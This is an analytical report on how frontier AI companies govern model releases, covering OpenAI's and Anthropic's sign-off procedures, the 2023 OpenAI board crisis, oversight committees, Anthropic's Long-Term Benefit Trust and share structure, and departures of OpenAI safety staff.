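The board and the trustees have to approve a report only when a comparison with competitors' models plays a major part in the decision. Anthropic has good reason to guard against such comparisons, since a company could use them to justify almost any release as long as some rival's model was worse. But because the requirement doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, the chief executive and the officer could accept a high risk on other grounds without the board's approval.

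The decision is joint, so the officer can refuse to approve a release. A refusal is less effective if the chief executive can then replace the officer with someone more willing.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind listed several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that might approve its response when a model came close to a threshold, but it did not say which of them had to. If a model had reached a threshold, general release required a governance body to find that its *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, was adequate. On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, because the launch depends on the committee's finding. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell whether any such body can act independently of the executives, and a committee of executives would add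 little.

Under Meta's framework, a leadership team reviews the evidence and can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Because the same team reviews and decides, there may be no separate recommendation to compare with the outcome.

xAI makes particular members of staff responsible for particular risks. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of its benchmarks to a deployment decision, so a member of staff who sees a bad result has no set way to hold up the launch.

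### What twelve frameworks scored on governance

Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks more systematically in December 2025, using 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks and govern the whole process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve.

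Two of the governance criteria directly concern sign-off. One is whether the company has an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for managing risk. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. The other is internal audit, in which staff independent of the teams they examine check whether the company follows its own procedures. Seven companies also scored 0% on that, though they may not be the same companies.

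An executive risk officer would advocate for the safety evidence among the people who make the decision. Internal auditors could tell the board if leadership went ahead without the SAG's review, which the board might otherwise never hear about.

The study measured what companies wrote, so a company that has auditors but does not mention them would score zero, and a company could score well for a risk officer whom nobody listens to. Many of the criteria also come from industries with decades of accident data, so they may require more precision than anyone can yet offer about AI.

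Some of the texts have since changed. OpenAI's May 2026 document for regulators mentions a chief compliance officer and ongoing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk managers follow the document. These reviews are closer to internal audit, but they cover the legal document, while the procedures of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) come under the older framework.

A company may test its models better than its framework suggests, but what the framework leaves out still matters for who has authority, because an employee who wants to stop a launch can't invoke an unwritten power.

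### Two weeks before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks. The company knows the model can give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. Its safety reviewers find that a patient attacker can get past the filters in an afternoon. They conclude that the safeguards are insufficient and will take two months to repair. The chief executive thinks the risk is tolerable and wants to keep the release date.

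At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would report that the safeguards were insufficient and recommend a remedy. Because it tries to keep its recommendations targeted, it might not ask for the full two-month delay, and could instead suggest releasing the model only to vetted laboratories while engineers repair the filters. A chief executive who accepted this would keep the release date and avoid much of the danger. Many real disputes probably end in a similar compromise.

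If the chief executive refuses the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership can declare the safeguards sufficient and launch. The SAG has no further step to take. The board could still reverse the decision, but someone would have to tell the directors within two weeks, and OpenAI does not require leadership to report that it has rejected a recommendation. SAG members could approach the board's Safety and Security Committee themselves, but they would be bypassing the person who decides whether to reappoint them. If the board acts after the launch, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights it has published.

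OpenAI promises to give other employees, if they ask, a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, which might well include details about biological weapons. An employee who obtained the summary could report a violation of the framework. But overruling the SAG is not itself a violation, because Appendix B allows leadership to do so. The employee would have to argue that the safeguards were insufficient, a question leadership has just decided.

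Some employees may be reluctant to ask. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. They addressed the letter to the SSC and the SAG, among others, because those bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", although one of the two cannot stop a launch.

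OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for launching a model above the High threshold and the safeguards it has put in place, though it may redact or summarise them. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, so readers of the system card might see a thorough case for the launch and never learn that the SAG had opposed it.

At Anthropic, the process depends largely on how the safeguards fall short. If the new model's filters are weaker than those on current models, perhaps because engineers wanted them to run faster, the launch would break Anthropic's commitment to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would need the board to amend the policy after consulting the LTBT, and Anthropic would have to publish the new text by the day it took effect. A willing board could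 do this within two weeks, but the chief executive could not do it alone.

More likely, the filters are as strong as before and the model is more dangerous. The launch might then break no commitment, and the chief executive and the officer would decide. If the officer sides with the reviewers, he or she can withhold approval. OpenAI gives nobody below its chief executive a comparable say in a release. If the officer sides with the chief executive, the reviewers are overruled, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals' models can already do. In that case the directors and trustees must approve the Risk Report, so they would learn of the risk and could refuse approval.

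A chief executive who wanted to avoid the board could argue that the risk is low in absolute terms, without referring to rivals. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when the risk is not low in absolute terms, so the company would have to defend the chief executive's argument in print, where outside experts could criticize it. The experts might have to wait for that defense, since a launch can come months before the next Risk Report.

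### One accountable decision-maker

Defenders of OpenAI's arrangement can say it is how companies normally work. The board hires a chief executive, the chief executive takes advice and decides, and everyone knows whom to blame if the decision is bad. A safety committee with a veto could block products without answering for the lost revenue. A chief executive who needed the committee's consent would also take much more care to fill it with agreeable people. Advisers without a veto may find it easier to be frank.

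This works well when the company bears the risk itself. If a product fails, the shareholders lose money and the board can replace the chief executive. OpenAI's framework deals with harms that could kill thousands of people who had no say in the launch, and replacing the chief executive afterwards would not help them.

In some industries that can harm outsiders, companies have a single chief executive but also give someone else the power to refuse. Under EU medicines law, a manufacturer cannot release a batch of a medicine until a Qualified Person, a specialist who is often an employee, has certified it, even if the chief executive objects. International banking standards call for a chief risk officer who has direct access to the board and cannot be dismissed without its approval. Drug companies and banks are still able to operate under these rules.

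The comparison is limited because the Qualified Person checks a batch against a specification, and AI companies have nothing so exact. A veto based on a holistic judgment would give a lot of power to a few people's opinions, and reviewers who misjudged the danger could delay useful products for months. These are reasons to hesitate over a veto, but they apply much less to a duty to report every rejected recommendation to the board's SSC before launch, which would leave the chief executive's authority intact.

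OpenAI itself has begun to involve more people in decisions about training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company wants a safety case, a structured set of safety documents, before it continues any such run on a frontier model. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Once the safety case is complete, someone from another team looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

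According to 卜, the guidelines go beyond version 2 in other ways. The SSC can see the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, they start a plan to pause every affected run.

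These are guidelines for training and do not cover launches. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The people with vetoes are also executives, and the chief executive may be able to replace them. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had already identified the bigger test as whether the next Preparedness Framework would make the company's emergency safeguards permanent.

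Even so, OpenAI now treats doubt differently in training and at launch. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Staff are therefore expected to pause a training run if they are unsure, but a model can be released over its reviewers' objections if the chief executive is confident enough. If OpenAI extended the training vetoes to releases, the head of safety could stop the launch in the two-week example without going to the board.

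## The board's power to overrule the chief executive

Inside a company, only the board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days. A month later, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides on releases and the board may reverse those decisions.

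### What the 2023 board could do

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. To raise money, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in control. It warned investors that its mission came before profit and advised them to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so they could make decisions that lost investors a lot of money without breaching that duty.

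The board had six members that November. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Four directors could remove the chief executive without any shareholder's consent, which gave the board more freedom to put safety ahead of revenue than most boards of large technology companies have had.

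### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, a phrase Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The directors gave no example. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch.

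The outcome then depended on people the board did not control. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed the letter.

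Many of the staff admired Altman, and OpenAI was arranging a share sale that would have let employees sell their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The directors had given them no specific reason to accept the loss. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so it could plausibly have rebuilt the company in-house. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

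Late on Tuesday the company announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he agreed to an investigation.

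### The disputed reasons

Shear said during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner gave a fuller account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and had sometimes misrepresented things to them. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

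*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, describes one such incident. Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman rejoined the board. When Toner repeated her criticisms two months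 later, Taylor pointed to the review.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director can think the current product is safe and still refuse to rely on a chief executive whose statements about the safety checks have proved wrong. WilmerHale's finding, as OpenAI summarised it, rules out a dispute over whether some model was too dangerous to release, but it does not cover whether Altman misinformed the board about safety processes. Both sides had an interest in their accounts, since Toner had lost her seat and the people who published the summary had already decided to work with Altman.

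Sutskever's reasons became public through the courts. In a deposition in October 2025, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, at their request, before the dismissal. He opened it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear. He testified that the board had rushed the process and that its members were inexperienced. The public accusations are mostly about how Altman managed people.

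### What the trial added

Sutskever gave the deposition for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and contributed $38 million in its early years. KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial reports that Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the founders' shared vision by pursuing profit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Murati, testifying by video, was asked whether she thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023. She paused for a long time and answered "Not always", according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. She said he had undermined her work and pitted other executives against one another. Sutskever told the court that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley described concerns about Altman's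 truthfulness.

This testimony makes it hard to dismiss the 2023 complaint as the invention of two outside directors with a cause, because Murati and Sutskever worked with Altman every day and had both publicly backed his return. But their complaints were about candour and management, and no testimony reported in the press described Altman overriding a safety finding.

The jury decided on 18 May that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, so the case ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its mission. Even a founder with money and lawyers had failed to hold them to it, though someone who sued in time might do better.

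### Would a framework have helped the directors?

In October 2023, OpenAI announced its preparedness team and promised a policy on catastrophic risks, so the framework it published on 18 December was already under way when the crisis began in November. During the crisis, the directors had no published thresholds or release procedure to appeal to, only the company's charter, a short 2018 statement of principles that promises safety in general terms.

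The crisis gives reason to doubt the framework's promise that the board can reverse a release. The 2023 directors had clear legal authority, a majority and no duty to maximise profit, but the staff and a commercial partner defeated them in four days. The same staff would have to carry out an order to withdraw a model.

However, reversing a launch is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular founder. Seven hundred people are unlikely to resign over a two-month delay, and investors often tolerate delays. A failed dismissal is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could reverse a launch, as long as the chief executive obeys. If the chief executive refuses, the directors' remaining remedy is dismissal, which failed in 2023.

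A published rule might also have made the directors' case easier to explain. They asked staff to accept a drastic decision based on three vague words. If a framework had existed and the chief executive had misreported whether a model had passed its review, the directors could have stated the breach in one sentence, and the employees who ran the review could have confirmed it. This is the best argument that a safety document can strengthen a board even when it gives the board no new powers.

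This power works only if the directors learn of the breach. Toner complained that the board received wrong information, and under the 2025 framework the safety group's reports no longer go straight to the directors.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, its first members were Altman, the chief executive it was meant to check, some of his fellow directors, and five employees who worked for him: Aleksander Mądry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

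OpenAI changed the committee's membership in September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board, became the committee's chairman, and Altman was no longer a member. A spokesperson declined to comment to Obsolete on Altman's departure from the committee. The other members were D'Angelo, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

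One of the four directors who dismissed Altman sat on the committee that could delay his launches. The committee became more independent but lost the staff who had inside knowledge of the models. Kolter can judge a technical argument, but he and the other members have other jobs and depend on what the company tells them.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's capped-profit structure had become an obstacle to raising money, and in October 2025 the company replaced it. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. Attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so OpenAI needed Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not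 to object. They agreed on conditions:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
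- The chair of the SSC may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and see what its directors see.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The third condition goes further than anything in the Preparedness Framework, because the SSC can stop a launch without showing that anyone broke a rule. Leadership cannot remove this power by rewriting the framework, because the SSC's authority now also rests on an agreement with two state governments. If OpenAI ignored an order from the committee, an attorney general could go to court. That makes the conditions the clearest example, at either company, of a safety power that an outside party could enforce.

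An attorney general cannot make the committee use its power. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The conditions required that, within a year, at least one more director sit only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards approve the company's budgets and revenue plans, but must disregard financial interests when they consider safety.

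The terms of OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent either. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change them if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". Staff and investors also have far more to lose than in 2023. By the time of the Musk trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about ten times its value in the share sale that the 2023 crisis interrupted.

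### Whether the board has ever reversed a release

No public report seems to describe the board or the SSC reversing a release decision. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

The best candidate for a case of a board overruling its chief executive is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI held back in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents this as the company's own choice, made because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither article suggests that the directors overruled anyone.

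The committee's power to overrule Altman may affect his decisions even if the committee never uses it. He may hold back a model because he expects the committee to object, or because Kolter has told him privately that it will. Alternatively, the committee may approve whatever reaches it. OpenAI could let outsiders tell the difference, without revealing anything about its models, by publishing each year how many launches the committee reviewed and how many it delayed or changed.

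### Whom Anthropic's trust appoints

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, instead changed who chooses its directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it thought its legal status insufficient because the law permits directors to balance the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. Stockholders normally elect directors and can replace them, so directors who made a costly choice for the public's sake might soon lose their seats.

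The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of shares that have no financial value and only let it elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. The number of board seats they control has grown over time and is now a majority. By 2024 they had filled only one seat, although they were entitled to more.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the seven-seat board as it stood in early October. The trust controlled four seats. It had given three to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was vacant. The other directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

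While one of the trust's four board seats was empty, its three directors could have voted together against a launch and still lost. Amodei, his sister and the investors' director could have tied the vote, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees could give their directors a majority by filling the seat.

Four of the five trustee positions were filled in October. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. No current trustee has that background,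 and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

That may be adequate for choosing directors, since people like Bernanke have long judged character and independence. But the trustees must also approve some Risk Reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and for that they need someone who can tell whether a comparison with rivals' models is sound.

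### What the trust can stop

Press accounts disagree on how much the trustees can do directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can choose the directors who oversee the executives.

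The trustees' power to approve certain Risk Reports may account for part of the difference. It gives them their only direct say in whether Anthropic goes ahead with a model. But they hold that power under the RSP, which the board can amend after merely consulting them. Their power to elect directors is more secure because it is in the company's charter.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, did not think that directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Amodei as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Soon after the OpenAI crisis, he said that nothing like it could happen at Anthropic. He explained to *Time* magazine in 2024 that these directors owe the same duties to stockholders as the others, and the magazine concluded that they probably couldn't take such a step. This was presumably meant to reassure customers and investors, but it was discouraging for anyone who hoped the trust would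 restrain the chief executive.

Israel's view may also have been too pessimistic about the law. Critics of the trust pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation may sacrifice shareholder value. Under Delaware law, a court will uphold their balancing of interests if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who documented a serious danger, considered the stockholders' losses and then removed the chief executive would have a good defence. But they would need to be much better prepared than OpenAI's directors were, and the staff could still leave.

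### Who can change the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and built in a way to undo it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the trust gained power. Fortune calls this a "kill switch" in the hands of investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not be sure that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

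loops found no provision in the charter filed before the listing that let stockholders override the trust. The trust's shares could be converted into ordinary ones only if the trustees agreed. Any mechanism for dissolving the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

Anthropic reorganised its voting rights for its stock market listing on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes five classes of shares, three of which determine who governs the company.

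| Share class | Holder | What it votes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| Class A | Public investors, and the founders' own stakes | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |

Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry a vote on a few specified matters. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders and the trust together elect the entire board, and public investors will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

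The founders' share protects the company against an investor revolt like the one that helped bring Altman back. Shareholders who wanted a faster launch could sell their stock but could not vote out the directors. The share also concentrates power in a small group that includes the chief executive, the chair of the board and both co-founders who have served as Responsible Scaling Officer. So far, everyone who has given the second signature on a release has also had a share in the controlling vote.

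On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. OpenAI's staff had no formal role in the 2023 dispute between its board and chief executive, and they prevailed by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a vote in the same kind of dispute, so if they sided with the chief executive against the trustees, they could win without threatening to leave. But a founder who wanted to get rid of an inconvenient trust would first have to persuade a workforce that Anthropic recruited partly on its reputation for safety.

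Lichtenberg explains that if the founders cannot agree on how to cast their 50.1%, those votes follow the split among Class A holders. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days, whereas the LTBT's share does not expire. The trust is therefore likely to matter most later, when ordinary shareholders may hold a majority of the general vote.

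### What Anthropic tells its investors

In the filing, Anthropic says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing does not rank the three. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety decisions, because the attorneys general allow them to consider only the mission, whereas Anthropic's directors can decide that a safety measure costs too much.

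Anthropic's directors are appointed more independently than OpenAI's, although OpenAI has the stricter duty. The people who choose a majority of Anthropic's directors have no stake in the company, while OpenAI's chief executive sits on the board of the foundation that appoints his company's directors. Combining the stricter duty with independent appointments would constrain a chief executive most.

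Outsiders have little chance of enforcing Anthropic's balancing duty. Delaware law lets stockholders sue over it, but not members of the public whom the company endangers. A safety-minded investor could sue, and would need only about $2 million of shares if the company were listed. But the court would ask whether the directors had followed a proper process in weighing the interests, and would not reweigh them itself.

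Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also stress how much discretion this leaves directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse his high offer, even if they distrusted him with a public forum, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that distrust into account. The form therefore protects directors who want to resist financial pressure but does not force reluctant ones to resist it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

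*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies put such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A frank statement that safety may come before revenue would similarly protect a board that later stopped a profitable launch, because investors would have been warned.

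Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was less frank on that point. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Apart from letting in outside evaluators, it does not plan to slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Its own safety policy treats this capability as among the most dangerous.

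Financial pressure on the directors is also growing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions. Mowshowitz found that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, but he also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The company will have to pay for that computing power whether or not the safety staff think the next model is ready, so the trust's directors would have to weigh a long delay against its ability to pay.

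## Departures of safety leaders and the treatment of internal dissent

Directors and trustees depend on the people who test a model to tell them when something is wrong with it. Those people can object internally, talk to someone outside the company, or resign. Many of the people who led safety work at OpenAI have left since 2023, and their parting statements are one of the few ways outsiders can learn how its leaders treat safety advice. Some described decisions that leaders made against their wishes. Others explained why they fear AI, which reveals little about who makes decisions at the company.

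### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

AI companies need the same scarce chips to train new models and to serve paying customers, so keeping the promise would leave OpenAI fewer for both. But the promise covered only 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, which would be 4% of the total if that power grew fivefold. The company also set no schedule for handing the chips over.

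Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to the promised 20% of computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into its four-year effort, so the company never had to show how it would have kept the promise. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to keep it, because the company had made the promise to its own employees in a blog post, and they had no contract or framework to invoke.

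### Leike's resignation and the reply

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike immediately followed with "I resigned". Fortune (2024) asked whether the safety team was gradually emptying out, since at least three other researchers had already left that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner had reportedly been fired for leaking information, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had also left.

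Three days later Leike gave his reasons on X. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike ran the team but could not always get the resources he asked for, so he was describing who had authority over safety work. His account matches what Fortune's sources said about the chips. He did not claim that OpenAI had released a dangerous model against his advice.

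Altman wrote that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do". He and Brockman then published a longer reply, reposted on a developers' forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* (2024). They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) and promised rigorous testing and careful consideration at every step. They cited the Preparedness Framework as evidence that the company was making its safety work systematic, and said it was fine if meeting their safety standard delayed releases. The framework has no rule on how much computing power safety research should get, so it did not address Leike's main complaint.

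Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under its leaders, and he named Altman as one of them. Outsiders did not yet know about his 2023 memo accusing Altman of lying. He may have changed his mind since writing it, but a friendly goodbye is poor evidence that the person leaving trusted the leadership.

The legal site Lawfare argued that these resignations made it harder to see the 2023 boardroom crisis as ordinary corporate politics. Researchers who worry about AI risk had strong reasons to stay at OpenAI, where they could influence some of the most advanced models, so they would probably not have left over something minor. The argument is reasonable but weaker for Leike, who within two weeks joined Anthropic, a rival with leading models of its own, to do similar research.

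### Control over what safety staff could publish

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That August he told Fortune (2024) that about half of the company's roughly thirty AGI safety specialists had left. He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it.

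He also said that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI had faced a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that the company had left him less and less freedom in what he could publish. He also expected people to take his warnings more seriously if they came from a nonprofit, because they often dismiss such claims from industry as hype. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He was less critical of the company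 than Kokotajlo was, which makes their shared complaint about publishing more credible.

These complaints also bear on whether safety documents voice what safety staff think. If other departments could decide what researchers published, outsiders could not assume that a company paper gave the researchers' full opinion. The documents might fail to constrain leaders and also leave out the staff's strongest warnings.

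In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who ran its Preparedness work, to a different job. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an anonymous former employee, whom it describes as senior, as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Other staff might have disagreed. If the former employee was right, the framework OpenAI had published seven months earlier depended heavily on the standing of one manager, whom leadership could reassign.

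### What leavers had to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or disclose the promise itself, Vox reported that month. If they refused, or later broke the agreement, they could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk equity that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

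Altman said he had not known about the terms, was embarrassed by them, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading that clause. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because a departing employee with most of their savings in the company would probably have kept quiet. Silence from people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaints. Those who left later could criticise the company more freely, but they still had to protect its confidential information, which might include the test results that would best support a warning.

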